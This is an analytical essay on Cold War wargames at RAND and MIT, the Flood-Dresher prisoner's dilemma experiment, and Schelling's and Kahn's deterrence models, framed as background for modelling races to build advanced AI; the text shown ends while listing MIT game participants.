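# Cold War Wargames That Contradicted Nuclear Strategy Models, and What They Suggest for Models of AI Races

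## Nuclear strategy models and the games played alongside them

Between 1950 and 1983, American strategists and officials played crisis games, in which teams acted as governments in an invented political and military crisis. Meanwhile, a small group of writers developed a theory of nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening a response that would make it not worth doing. The games did not always match the theory. Players sometimes held back where the theory implied a strike, misread moves the other team had meant as clear signals, or failed to stop a nuclear war that began small. This disagreement matters again because researchers now write similar models of races to build advanced AI, in which competing developers or states trade off safety against speed.

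Strategists relied on theory and games because they had little experience of nuclear war. The United States had dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, but no two nuclear powers had fought each other with nuclear weapons. The physicist Herman Kahn, one of the best-known writers on nuclear strategy, wrote in *On Escalation* (1965, excerpted by the Hudson Institute) that nuclear war was too far from experience for historical analogies to help much, so many doctrines had to rest on abstract analysis. *Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics with Analytic Gaming* (Lytwyn, 2017) gives this lack of experience as one reason the United States took up wargames. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) was written by two social scientists at the RAND Corporation, a California research organisation that worked largely for the US Air Force. It claimed that games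 taught the players, turned up problems for research, and tested strategy "prior to the test made by history itself".

The economist Thomas Schelling had a deeper reason for wanting human players. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an analyst can work out the best play alone. A nuclear crisis is a mixed-motive game, in which each side wants to prevail but both want to avoid a ruinous war, so each must guess how the other will interpret a hint. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argued that no analyst can deduce the result from first principles, any more than he can prove by deduction that a joke is funny, and that finding out takes at least two people. He thought much of the theorising about limited war amounted to games analysts had played in their heads. He wanted experiments to test, for example, whether players keep a war small more often when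 they can talk freely, when they can communicate only through their moves, or when one side can send messages more easily than it can receive them. He also warned that nobody could simulate a limited war in a laboratory, and that laboratory results would not transfer directly to the real world.

### Formal models and doctrinal models

This literature uses the word "model" in two senses. A formal model is a theory written as players, options, payoffs and information, from which an analyst calculates behaviour. A doctrinal model is a theory of how an adversary will respond, stated in words in a plan or doctrine and not based on such a calculation.

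Daniel Ellsberg, then a strategist at RAND, set out a simple formal model of threats in a 1959 lecture, published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968). The model is a table with four cells. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept a refusal or punish it. Once each outcome has a number, the victim's choice can be calculated from how likely he thinks punishment is. If he loses 2 by complying, 10 by resisting and being punished, and nothing by resisting unpunished, he should comply when he puts the chance of punishment above one in five. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, attempted the harder task of explicitly modeling two rational players, each afraid of what the other fears, whose expectations about each other raise the chance that one of them attacks.

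The best-known doctrinal model is Kahn's escalation ladder, which has forty-four rungs. Escalation is an increase in the violence or geographic scope of a conflict. Duck of Minerva's *The ladder of escalation* (2006) summarizes the rungs as running from "ostensible crisis" to "spasm" war, an all-out and unthinking nuclear exchange. The ladder has no payoffs on its rungs and no rule for predicting when a leader will climb to the next. Kahn called it a methodological device, a convenient list of options for someone thinking about a two-sided confrontation, and elsewhere, as Arms Control Wonk (2009) quotes him, "a generalized (or abstract) scenario". He added that none of the paths up it was inevitable. The predictions that matter are in the prose he wrote to accompany the ladder, where he described how governments would behave at particular rungs.

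NATO's plans to halt a Soviet advance in Europe with a few nuclear weapons belong in the same class. They relied on the planners' judgement that Soviet leaders would see the danger and stop, not on a stated set of Soviet payoffs.

A game can therefore contradict a doctrine without contradicting game theory. If a Soviet team answers NATO's warning shot with a full attack, that is evidence against NATO's plan but not against game theory, since no one had used game theory to calculate that the warning shot would work. Writers on the Cold War games sometimes conflate the two, and Schelling's work makes this easy because he wrote both formally and informally. Some of his work uses payoff tables and formulas, but in *Arms and Influence*, Schelling (1966) argues mostly in words and by example. Anne-Marie Slaughter notes in her introduction to a later edition that some economists admired him for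 resisting the trend towards formalisation.

### Four assumptions

Both kinds of model rested on four assumptions that people playing a game could test. The theorists had more reservations about these assumptions than their reputations suggest.

Any formal model needs players who choose according to their payoffs. Schelling openly adopted the working assumption that people act on a conscious calculation of advantage, based on a consistent set of values. He defended the assumption because it made theory possible, and said that the results might prove "either a good approximation of reality or a caricature". In his 1966 book he asked strategists to plan also for the frightened, hot-headed decision that a leader might make at the peak of a crisis.

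Deterrence also depends on the belief that leaders will carry out nuclear threats. The bluntest such threat was the American policy of massive retaliation in the 1950s, which promised an overwhelming nuclear response to aggression. Ellsberg was among the theorists who saw early that a threat is inherently implausible when carrying it out would also hurt the country making it. *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of Schelling's 1966 book, examined threats that commit a country to an act it might prefer not to take. One way to make such threats believable was to remove the choice. American troops in Europe served as a "trip wire" because a Soviet attack would involve the United States whether or not its leaders still wished to be involved. Kahn included deliberate nuclear strikes on his escalation ladder, but he thought it would be short-sighted for the United States to cross the nuclear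 threshold (the point at which a side first uses a nuclear weapon) for some military convenience.

The theorists also counted on an adversary to understand calibrated moves as they were intended. A signal is a move made to tell the adversary something about one's intentions or resolve. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling treated the American steps in the Berlin and Cuban crises as signals to an enemy as well as preparations to fight. Kahn relied on shared understanding most at one rung, the line between using and not using nuclear weapons, which he thought was clearer and more easily understood than any other limit once a war had begun. Schelling did not take such understanding for granted, however. In 1960 he had insisted that only trial could show whether one side would take the other's hint.

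The last assumption, escalation control, is that the parties can hold a nuclear war at a chosen level or stop it by agreement. Kahn is its main author. According to Prospect, he wrote in 1960 as though escalation would probably be uncontrollable, but the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 suggested that leaders could manage a confrontation step by step. By 1965, in a passage in the Hudson Institute's selection, he expected that after a nuclear exchange everyone would be "extraordinarily cautious of the dangers of escalation", provided that most or all of the nuclear powers had reliable command and control and understood the tactics of controlled response. He also thought that two or three uses of nuclear weapons would weaken the barrier against further ones, so that uncontrolled escalation was more likely after a later use than after the first. Schelling was less definite. He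 wrote that if one country exploded a single weapon on another's territory and the victim struck back in kind, the process might taper off or it might explode. Proud Prophet, a 1983 Pentagon game, tested this assumption with senior players.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling proposed that a government whose threat of war would not be believed could threaten a risk of war instead. An enemy is unlikely to believe a government that says "we will destroy us both", but the government may get its way if it starts something dangerous that it cannot be sure of stopping. He compared this with two people in a rowing boat. Rocking the boat works better than saying "Row, or I'll tip us over", because the boat might really capsize.

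The threat has to be large enough to sway the adversary and small enough for the threatener to bear. Schelling gave a formula for the upper limit. Suppose success is worth 1 to the threatener, disaster is worth −Y, and r is the chance that disaster strikes by accident before the adversary can comply. The threat is worth making only if (1 − r) − rY is greater than zero, which means r must be less than 1/(1 + Y). If disaster is 99 times as bad as success is good, the risk must be below 1 per cent.

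Brinkmanship is the deliberate creation of such a shared risk. Schelling describes the brink as a slope that steepens towards a chasm, where a climber may slip despite his best efforts and drag down the adversary roped to him. A cliff with a firm edge would be useless for threatening the adversary, because neither climber would believe that the other would jump.

An invented example shows when each side yields. Two governments, North and South, are in a dispute. Each gets a payoff of 1 for winning and −1 for yielding. War gives North −11 and South −6. The crisis moves in steps. If neither government yields, the chance of war is 1 per cent at the first step, then 3, 6 and 12 per cent at the next three. Each government thinks the other has a 20 per cent chance of yielding at any given step.

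At each step, North compares yielding now, which loses 1 for certain, with holding on once more and yielding at the next step. If North holds on, South yields with probability 0.2 and North gains 1. With probability 0.8 South also holds on, and North then faces war, a loss of 11, with that step's probability p, and otherwise loses 1 by yielding. The expected value of holding on is therefore 0.2 − 0.8 × [11p + (1 − p)]. South's calculation is the same, except that its loss from war is 6.

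| Step | Chance of war if both hold on | Value of holding on, North | Value of holding on, South |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.68 | −0.64 |
| 2 | 3% | −0.84 | −0.72 |
| 3 | 6% | −1.08 | −0.84 |
| 4 | 12% | −1.56 | −1.08 |

North holds on for two steps and yields at step 3, where holding on has become worse than the loss of 1 from yielding. South would not have yielded until step 4. The break-even risks are 5 per cent for North and 10 per cent for South. By the time North yields, the two governments have together run a risk of about 4 per cent of a war that neither wanted. If the only threat available had been certain war, holding on would have been worth −8.6 to North and −4.6 to South, so neither could have made the threat credibly.

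The theory thus expects a sensible player to yield once the risk passes a certain point. If a team in a game backs down before anyone has fired a nuclear weapon, its behavior is consistent with the theory.

The example assumes the one-in-five chance, which a full formal model has to derive. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) did this for the Cuban missile crisis in *We haven't got but one more day*, with one step for each of the thirteen days. Each side knows the harm C that war would do to it, but knows only that the other side's C lies between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. Winning is worth W = 1 and losing does harm L = 1. The calculation starts from the final day, when war is certain unless somebody yields. If the other side yields with probability q, yielding has an expected value of −(1 − q)L and defiance has an expected value of qW − (1 − q)C, so a side should yield if C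 exceeds L + Wq/(1 − q). Working backwards gives a similar threshold for each earlier day. The governments that dread war most yield first, so a side that has not yielded by late in the crisis faces a tougher opponent than at the start.

The model put the chance of disaster near 50 per cent on the last Saturday of the crisis, if the crisis lasted that long, and near 60 per cent over the whole crisis. But Dixit and colleagues say they guessed the inputs, including a daily risk that starts at 1 per cent, passes through President Kennedy's own estimates of 20 per cent or more, and reaches certainty on the final day. Changing the assumed range of losses from war made little difference to the result, but the daily risks matter a great deal, and people inside the government at the time disagreed about them by a factor of about a hundred. Ellsberg, who served on a working group during the crisis,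 and his immediate superiors put the chance of war between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. He later learned how far the leaders had been losing control, and decided that the much higher estimates of more senior officials had been right.

The chance in Schelling's threat comes from that loss of control, which does not require mad leaders. In a crisis, he wrote, a government's decision may depend on who is in the room, which studies the staff have finished, and how forcefully one adviser speaks. No plan covers every contingency. A matrix with one player called "the United States" leaves these factors out, but a crisis game roughly restores them, because each government in the game is a group of people arguing.

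### How a crisis game runs

A crisis game usually has two teams, Blue for the United States (with or without its allies) and Red for the Soviet Union. A control team writes the scenario, decides the results of moves, and usually plays every other country. Lytwyn, who designed such games for the US government, describes the cycle as move, adjudication, move. The teams first read a history of the events leading up to the crisis. Each then debates in private and writes down what it will do, often with branch plans that depend on what the other team does. Control compares the two sets of orders, decides the outcome, and gives both teams an account of the new situation, and they plan again. Note-takers record why each team chose as it did. In a good design, each team also writes down what it meant a move to convey, and the opposing team is asked how it interpreted the move, so that the organisers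 can compare the two afterwards. At the end the players meet to discuss what happened, and they often learn only then what the other side had been trying to tell them.

Lytwyn advises designers who want to study escalation to begin with tension already high between the teams, because there is rarely enough time or money to play several moves just to get them there. This is sensible, but a game that opens in mid-crisis can't be used to estimate how often governments get into crises.

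Most crisis games use free play, in which a team may attempt any plausible move. In fixed-rule games such as chess, and in computer simulations, players or programs choose from a list set by the designer. A team in free play can make a move that no theorist anticipated, but the result depends on an umpire's opinion rather than a fixed rule.

A laboratory experiment gives up realism for control. Schelling cites one by the mathematician Merrill Flood, who had two people play the same small payoff table a hundred times without speaking. They could make money only by settling on the same cell at each play, and could share it only by working out a pattern of alternation through their moves. Flood set the payoffs himself and could watch the same choice repeatedly, whereas the organisers of a crisis game generally see each situation once, with one group of players.

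Scripted exercises look much more like crisis games, with the same maps and officers, but the organisers decide in advance how the crisis will develop. They introduce events, which gamers call "injects", and watch how the staff cope. If the crisis turns nuclear, the script may be the cause. Lytwyn wants the control group to work only from the players' orders, so that any escalation results from their decisions. Even then, the reasons for it can be hard to identify. Players in a crisis game aren't given a table of payoffs, so an analyst who wants to compare the result with a formal model has to infer what they valued from what they said and did.

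## Whether players choose as the payoffs direct: RAND's experiments of 1950 to 1956

### A hundred rounds for pennies

In January 1950 two RAND mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, tested whether people choose as their payoffs direct. Their two subjects, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, had exact payoffs, unlike players in a crisis game. They played the same small game a hundred times, communicating only through their choices, and each earned the total of his payoffs in pennies. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth 1993) gives the payoff table, which is not the one from Flood's experiment on alternation that Schelling cited. The first number in each cell is Alchian's payoff in cents and the second is Williams's. "Cooperate" and "defect" are the usual names for the choices, though Alchian and Williams just picked a row or a column.

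| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alchian defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

Alchian does better by defecting whatever Williams does. Defecting earns him 1 cent instead of half a cent if Williams cooperates, and lets him break even instead of losing a cent if Williams defects. Williams also does better by defecting, which earns him 2 cents instead of 1 if Alchian cooperates, and half a cent instead of a loss of 1 if Alchian defects. Two players who each want as much money as possible should therefore both defect.

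This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only his own choice. Over a hundred rounds it pays Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents, while steady cooperation would pay Alchian 50 cents and Williams a dollar. Flood and Dresher expected this gap to make the game a hard test for the equilibrium. Later in 1950 the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about two prisoners that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name.

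Playing a hundred times doesn't change the equilibrium if both players know when the game will end. Nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both should defect then. Nothing a player does in round 99 can affect that, so both should defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Alchian and Williams did not play like this. According to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, a short account of the results, Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78. Roth gives their earnings as 40 cents and 65 cents. Only one combination fits all these figures: both men cooperated in 60 rounds, Alchian alone defected in 18, Williams alone defected in 8, and both defected in 14. Mutual defection, the equilibrium outcome, should have occurred in every round but occurred in about one in seven.

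Alchian began by expecting both players to defect, while Williams saw that both would earn more by cooperating. *Incentivized Experiments* (Healy, 2026) describes the cycles that followed. Williams would break a run of mutual defection by cooperating. Alchian would join him for a while and then defect, and Williams would punish him before trying to cooperate again. Alchian was unhappy that he was earning less than Williams. Both men kept logs of their thoughts, and Williams wrote "The stinker" after one defection. The cycles grew longer, and both men cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

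Dresher and Flood took this as evidence that people do not generally choose equilibrium strategies. They thought a principle of splitting the difference would fit such games better. Flood's report *Some Experimental Games*, written in 1952 and published in 1958, covers six experiments. He concluded from one of them that people who play the same game repeatedly start near an equilibrium and then look for a better one.

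### Nash's reply

John Nash, the mathematician who had defined the equilibrium, was also at RAND, and he told Flood and Dresher that their experiment was flawed as a test of it. A hundred rounds between the same two people, he wrote, amount to "one large multimove game". A strategy in that larger game is a complete plan for responding to anything the other player does. Nash agreed that constant defection was still the only exact equilibrium. But he described another pair of strategies that is very close to an equilibrium, in which each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for the rest of the game.

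Cooperating for all 100 rounds is close to an equilibrium. If Williams cooperates only as long as Alchian does, the best Alchian can do is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns him 50.5 cents instead of 50. Williams can raise his own earnings from 100 cents to 101 in the same way. Each man therefore gives up only about 1 per cent by cooperating to the end, and he would lose money by defecting much earlier. If nobody knows which round will be the last, cooperation can be an exact equilibrium. With these payoffs, that requires at least a two-in-three chance of another round after each one.

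Nash doubted that anyone could reason properly back through a hundred rounds. He thought players would behave roughly as if the game had no fixed end, with a flurry of aggression in the last few rounds and perhaps some earlier attacks to test the opponent. This fairly describes what Alchian and Williams did, although Nash wrote it after seeing the results. He was surprised by how much money they had failed to collect. "One would have thought them more rational," he wrote. He suggested rotating the players and telling nobody what the others had chosen until all the trials were over, which would remove the interaction between rounds. Dresher and Flood printed his comments and said that these would not change their interpretation.

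Later research mostly supports Nash. People who play a prisoner's dilemma only once choose much as the payoffs direct. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, ran something close to the experiment Nash had suggested. They paid students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, to play prisoner's dilemmas that lasted a minute, each against a new, anonymous partner. They kept the payoffs for the whole minute the same but varied how often the players could respond to each other. When each student's payoff depended on a single choice, mutual cooperation fell to zero once the students had some practice. It was about 30 per cent when the minute had eight rounds, and close to 80 per cent when students could switch at any moment.

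The exact equilibrium still fails to predict how people play repeated games. Players in an eight-round game know which round is last, so they should defect throughout, just as they should in a single round. Friedman and Oprea also review experiments in which people played ten-round games against a series of opponents. Even with plenty of practice, most players cooperated at first, began to defect around the fifth round, and rarely cooperated after the eighth. The economist Roy Radner's assumption that players will settle for slightly less than the best possible result fits this behavior better, because in a long game a player never loses much by waiting until near the end to defect.

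One pair of players could not settle the question, and other early experiments gave different results. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, discussed studies in which players cooperated little even in repeated games. He attributed the disagreement mainly to technique, since economists and psychologists had different interests and set up their experiments differently.

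It is also unclear what Alchian wanted. If he disliked earning less than Williams, the pennies were only part of his payoff, and an equilibrium calculated from them was not the equilibrium of the game he was playing. Nash and three colleagues soon met a related problem in their own experiments. Roth reports that they found players in symmetrical games often agreed on equal shares, and that they advised experimenters to use unsymmetrical games so that no split would look obviously fair. Flood and Dresher's game was already unsymmetrical, and Alchian seems to have minded that.

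### A nuclear standoff as a prisoner's dilemma

John von Neumann, the mathematician who co-wrote the founding book of game theory, believed that the United States and the Soviet Union were in a prisoner's dilemma. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur*, explains the reasoning. Defecting means striking first. If the other side is going to wait, a surprise attack may destroy its weapons or its will to retaliate, and if it is going to strike, it is better to strike before it does. By this reasoning, each government should attack at once, whatever it expects the other to do. Nash's point about repetition doesn't apply, because a country that loses everything in the first round can't punish anyone in the second.

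Neither government attacked the other with nuclear weapons in four decades of Cold War, and Field concludes that real governments did not behave like the rational, self-interested players of the theory. But von Neumann may instead have had the wrong payoffs. Field says the situation is a prisoner's dilemma if there is "some possibility" that a first strike would disarm the enemy, but a small possibility isn't enough. Suppose that disarming the enemy is worth 1, suffering retaliation is worth -99, and peace is worth 0. Against an enemy who will wait, striking first is better than waiting only if the strike has a more than 99 per cent chance of success. If the chance is lower, each side does best to wait if it expects the other to wait, but may still do better to strike if it expects an attack. This is the reciprocal fear of surprise attack that Schelling had tried to model, and two entirely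 self-interested governments in this situation could remain at peace for a long time.

### The mathematicians' Cold War Game

In the mid-1950s, RAND's mathematics and social science divisions built rival games about international politics, and each called its own the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs both from RAND's archives. Players used nuclear weapons several times in the mathematicians' game but never in the social scientists' game.

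Olaf Helmer and Alexander Mood, who guided the mathematicians' design, hoped to use the game to test real strategies. If one player followed a set strategy for the United States and the others reacted much as foreign governments would, the outcome should show where that strategy would lead. Mood wanted the tests to be repeatable, which required fixed rules and quantities. The designers could use their judgement when they wrote the rules, but Helmer did not want political experts to use theirs during play. He described a player as "something like an analogue computer" that took in stimuli from the game and produced decisions.

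The players jointly ran nineteen countries over two weeks, each player representing a centre of power rather than a single country. The countries had simple economies with five commodities. Players could trade, form alliances, take control of countries, and use underground organisations to start strikes, sabotage armies or overthrow governments. The military rules covered foreign bases, troop deployments, and conventional and atomic war, but not accidental or unauthorised launches. The mathematicians played with open boards, so anyone could see what the others had.

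Players could also look up what a hydrogen bomb would do. Emery reproduces the table of losses, which has three levels of attack.

| Attack | When it applies | Capital lost | Population lost | Military forces lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Nobody has hit the attacker earlier that year, and nobody hit the target the year before | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Level 2 | Otherwise | 30% | 15% | 15% |
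| Level 3 | All cases | 60% | 40% | 30% |

In every case, a quarter of the target's effective population went into emergency service the following year. If a country suffered several attacks in one year, only the heaviest losses counted. The table does not define a Level 3 attack, though its losses suggest a heavier kind of bombing.

Suppose Blue and Red each start with 100 units of capital, 100 million people and 100 units of military forces, and neither has been attacked recently. Blue strikes first with a Level 1 attack, which leaves Red with 50 units of capital, 70 million people and 70 units of forces. Red strikes back the same year, but only at Level 2 because Blue has already hit it. This leaves Blue with 70 units of capital, 85 million people and 85 units of forces. If "effective population" means the survivors, emergency service takes another 17.5 million people from Red's workforce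 the next year and 21.25 million from Blue's.

| | Before the war | Blue, which struck first | Red, which struck second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Population (millions) | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Military forces | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Population left for other work the next year (millions) | 100 | 63.75 | 52.5 |

Both countries are worse off than they would have been at peace, but Blue has lost half as many people as Red and is now the stronger. The rules therefore gave players a reason to strike first. A player who cared about being ahead of his rival could gain from a nuclear war. One who only wanted to keep his country safe would prefer peace, but he would still do better to strike than to wait for an attack he expected. The rules also limited losses, since no attack could destroy a country and a second attack in the same year added nothing unless it was heavier than the first.

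Emery describes two plays in which players used nuclear weapons. In one, recorded in the minutes of a May 1954 RAND meeting, the American and Soviet players began by dropping hydrogen bombs on each other. A third player, representing an invented Middle East, then occupied both countries. The other, the final play, began with the world as it was at the time, ran for the equivalent of about two years, and ended when atomic war broke out.

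It is hard to say why the players did this. RAND recorded the whole two-week game in 1954, but when Emery did his research it no longer had a machine that could play the recordings. He allows that the players may not have taken the game seriously, or may have been testing its limits. The loss table suggests a simpler reason, that they were following the incentives in the rules. Those incentives can't fully explain their choices, because two players who weaken each other when they also face a third have made a mistake even by those rules. The surviving table also dates from 1955, so the 1954 players may have had different figures.

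RAND's social scientists complained loudly that the game was unrealistic. The only political scientist among the players said it left no room for real political action. Helmer replied that the players had bribed, threatened and subverted one another throughout, and that he had not aimed for detailed realism. But he accepted that the game had been mainly educational and had produced no definite scientific results.

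### The social scientists' Cold War Game

Herbert Goldhamer, Hans Speier, Joseph Goldsen and Victor Hunt designed a different game in response. They thought that culture, psychology and emotion mattered most in international politics and that nobody could quantify them. In Emery's account, they also thought the mathematicians still relied on judgement but hid it in the variables. For the loss table, for example, somebody had to decide that a country would do less damage in reply than it had just suffered, and the players then had to accept that decision as a fact about nuclear war.

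The social scientists' players took the parts of senior government officials. The last play had American, Soviet and Western European teams of three people each. Goldhamer and Speier noted in their 1959 account that all the players had spent time in the country they represented and knew many members of its ruling groups. A team wrote down each move with a date and handed it in secret to the referees, who could ask for the team's reasons and expected results. They decided whether the government could really have made such a move, though the team could argue the point. The referees also controlled what the other teams found out, and could leak part of a move or give out false information.

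Other players formed a committee that played "Nature". They introduced events that no government controlled, such as famines, popular disturbances, technical discoveries and the deaths of important people. Goldhamer thought that without these events the game would reduce reality to what governments chose to start. Goldhamer and Speier compared Nature's role to that of fortune or God's will in older political writing.

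The game was free play, but only the American team could follow whatever strategy it thought best, regardless of the current administration's policy or domestic politics. Every other team had to do what it believed its government would do.

The play was deliberately slow because Goldhamer wanted the players to argue over each move. In 1954 he wrote that he was not trying to develop a quick and effective way of testing Cold War strategies, but in 1959 he and Speier made the more ambitious claim that games could test strategy.

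RAND's social scientists played the game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two plays took a few days and served largely to work out the design. A dozen RAND staff members spent about half their time on the third play for four weeks in the summer of 1955. Three senior State Department officers joined the fourth, which took nearly all the players' time in April 1956. Herman Kahn was one of the consultants on technical questions. No team used a nuclear weapon in any of the four plays.

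Goldsen's assessment of the fourth play, which Emery quotes, describes some of what the players did instead. The Soviet team modernised its forces but followed a "peaceful" foreign policy, pressing its case by economic, cultural and political means. This divided NATO. The European players became more aware of how many people an atomic war in Europe would kill, and did not want to spend heavily on defence until someone convinced them that the weapons and tactics made sense. The French team kept changing its government and its commitments, which frustrated the Americans. The allies' discussions still produced an analysis of how the United States might share nuclear weapons with Europe, which Goldsen considered one of the most useful results.

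W. P. Davison, another RAND social scientist, described the players' caution in a 1958 paper. Players acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility", he wrote, and the game sometimes exhausted them. Some had called for bold policies in the classroom or in print and had criticised Western leaders as timid, but once they had to make policy themselves, they were usually just as cautious as those leaders. Davison added that players tended to judge real foreign policy differently afterwards.

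### Whether realism explains the restraint

Emery argues that the social scientists' players held back because the realism of their game engaged their moral judgement. He draws on Aristotle, for whom good judgement depends on the particular circumstances and not on a general rule, and on Hume, who thought that moral judgement required feeling for other people. In Emery's view, players who had to act as officials in an uncertain world felt the seriousness of their decisions, including what they would do to others, while players working with fixed percentages could launch a nuclear attack without feeling that.

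The players' accounts give this some support. Goldhamer and Speier, whom Emery quotes, thought the game had given players insight into the "moral and intellectual difficulties" of making foreign policy. Davison's remark shows at least that the players took the consequences seriously. But all three were hardly neutral, since Goldhamer and Speier had designed the game, Davison was their colleague, and they were all promoting it as a method.

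Emery found no explicit argument about the morality of nuclear weapons in the records of either game. He attributes this to the technical language of nuclear strategy, in which moral objections sounded emotional and inexpert, so people kept them to themselves. His explanation is plausible but difficult to test, because players who kept quiet about their moral objections would leave the same records as players who had none.

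Emery calls the comparison a strong test because the two games took place at the same institution in the same period, but they differed in much more than realism. The instructions alone could account for much of the result. The Soviet team had to act as it thought the Soviet government would, so its peaceful policy is evidence of what RAND's specialists and a State Department officer expected from Moscow, rather than of how people choose when they face a set of payoffs. And since the Soviet team made no very aggressive moves, the American team in that play had little occasion to consider using nuclear weapons.

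The referees could also reject a move that did not fit a country's past decisions. They might well have rejected an opening attack with hydrogen bombs, which the mathematicians' rules allowed. The social scientists' players were regional specialists and officials, who may have been more cautious than mathematicians before the game began.

Secrecy could have either discouraged or encouraged a first strike. A player who can see his rival's forces on an open board and look up the damage in a table can calculate whether striking first will leave him ahead. A player without this information has more reason to be careful, but also more reason to fear a surprise attack.

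The games also had different purposes. The mathematicians wanted to run a strategy through to its outcome, so a player who started a nuclear war still gave them a result. Goldhamer wanted discussion, which a nuclear war would probably have cut short. To test whether realism alone made the difference, RAND would have had to run both games with the same people, rules and losses, and change only the role-play.

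Four plays is also a very small sample. If players used nuclear weapons in one play out of three on average, four peaceful plays in a row would happen about one time in five. The four plays were not independent, either. Six of the eight people in the first play took part again in the fourth, and two of the game's designers, Goldsen and Hunt, were on the American team.

The most obvious alternative to Emery's explanation is that players held back out of self-interest, because they feared retaliation. Emery concedes that self-interest is at least as plausible as ethics if one looks only at the social scientists' game. But he argues that self-interest and deterrence should have restrained the players in both games, and the mathematicians' players did not hold back. He adds that deterrence can't account for the emotional burden the players described.

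This answer fails because a nuclear war was not equally bad for a self-interested player in both games. On the 1955 figures, a player in the mathematicians' game who struck first at Level 1 would lose 15 per cent of his population if his rival replied in kind, and he could go on playing. In the social scientists' game he had no assurance that the damage would stop there. The same self-interested person could reasonably attack in the first game and hold back in the second. The emotional burden doesn't settle the question either, since a player may feel crushing responsibility for his own country's survival without thinking much about the enemy's dead.

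Emery may still be right that the social scientists' players held back partly out of conscience. A better test is a crisis in which the adversary has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, as in some of the later MIT games that copied the role-play format.

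## Whether leaders would use nuclear weapons: the games of 1958 to 1972

### Believing a threat and carrying it out

Deterrence depends on what the adversary believes. In Ellsberg's table, the victim complies if its own estimate of the chance of punishment is high enough. An American threat to answer an invasion of West Germany with nuclear weapons could therefore hold Soviet forces back if Moscow believed the president would probably carry it out, even if the president had privately decided never to do so.

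Deterrence needs adversaries to believe nuclear threats, but it does not need leaders who would act on them. Doctrines such as massive retaliation assumed both the belief and the willingness to act. A secret game can test only the willingness. If American officials playing their own government refuse to use nuclear weapons, that is some evidence that real leaders would refuse too. The game reveals little about Soviet beliefs, because the Soviet government never saw it and Americans played the Soviet team. Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist who ran such games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), warned in *Political Gaming* (1959) that "culture-bound Americans" might not react as the people they were imitating would.

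In some formal models, an adversary believes a threat only if the government making it would be willing to carry it out. If each government knows the other's payoffs, the adversary can work out whether the threatener would gain by acting on its threat, and can ignore the threat if it would not. Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour apply this reasoning to nuclear war in their book *Perfect Deterrence*, which *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* cites. They argue that nuclear threats are not credible because carrying them out would bring every actor its worst outcome. Evidence that leaders are unwilling to use nuclear weapons matters a great deal to a model like this, because it implies that the enemy would not believe their threats.

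The result changes if the adversary is unsure of the payoffs. Suppose Moscow thinks that one president in four would retaliate but cannot tell which kind it faces. That is above the one-in-five threshold in Ellsberg's example, so Moscow should comply. The three presidents who would never retaliate are then as well protected as the one who would. If retaliation would hurt Moscow ten times as much as in that example, any chance of it above 2 per cent is enough to deter. Even if officials almost always held back in games, an adversary who had read the records might still have had reason to be careful.

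President Richard Nixon is a real example of a leader privately unwilling to order an all-out nuclear war. According to the Star Tribune, he once sat through a briefing and test exercise on the American nuclear war plan. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that Nixon obviously worried about the "lightly tossed-about millions of deaths". Afterwards Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, was sure that Nixon would never order such a war. American deterrence could survive Nixon's unwillingness as long as Soviet leaders did not reach the same conclusion.

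Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance is meant to work even when leaders are unwilling to use nuclear weapons, since a war may start without anybody choosing it. The political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott have questioned how far this holds. According to the Watson Institute's *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), they ask how chance can give a government leverage while its leaders still choose whether to escalate. If leaders keep that choice throughout a crisis, their willingness to escalate matters even when neither side has threatened to start a war deliberately.

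### Bloomfield's games at MIT

Bloomfield copied the role-play format of RAND's social scientists but made the games much shorter, so that busy people could take part. His first game, POLEX I, brought senior scholars and officials to Endicott House, an MIT property outside Boston, for three days in September 1958. Ten teams dealt with a coup against the communist government of Poland. Some represented groups of countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, because Bloomfield expected the crisis to reach the United Nations.

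POLEX II, in September 1960, had only an American and a Soviet team, each with seven members, including a military adviser. The crisis was a Soviet-backed revolt against a pro-Western government in a poor country. As in RAND's game, only the American team could depart from its real government's policy (Bloomfield 1961, *The Political Exercise*). The teams never met during play, and a control team of two umpires and five consultants handled their written moves. The game lasted three and a half days, with four rounds and a joint discussion on the last morning.

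By early 1965 MIT had run nine games. *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience* (Barringer and Whaley, 1965) lists the employers of all 148 players.

| Employer or occupation | Players |
|---|---|
| Universities | 48 |
| Defense Department and armed services | 38 |
| Private organisations, including research corporations and foundations | 22 |
| State Department | 18 |
| Central Intelligence Agency, arms control agency and information agency | 12 |
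| Students | 9 |
| President's staff | 1 |

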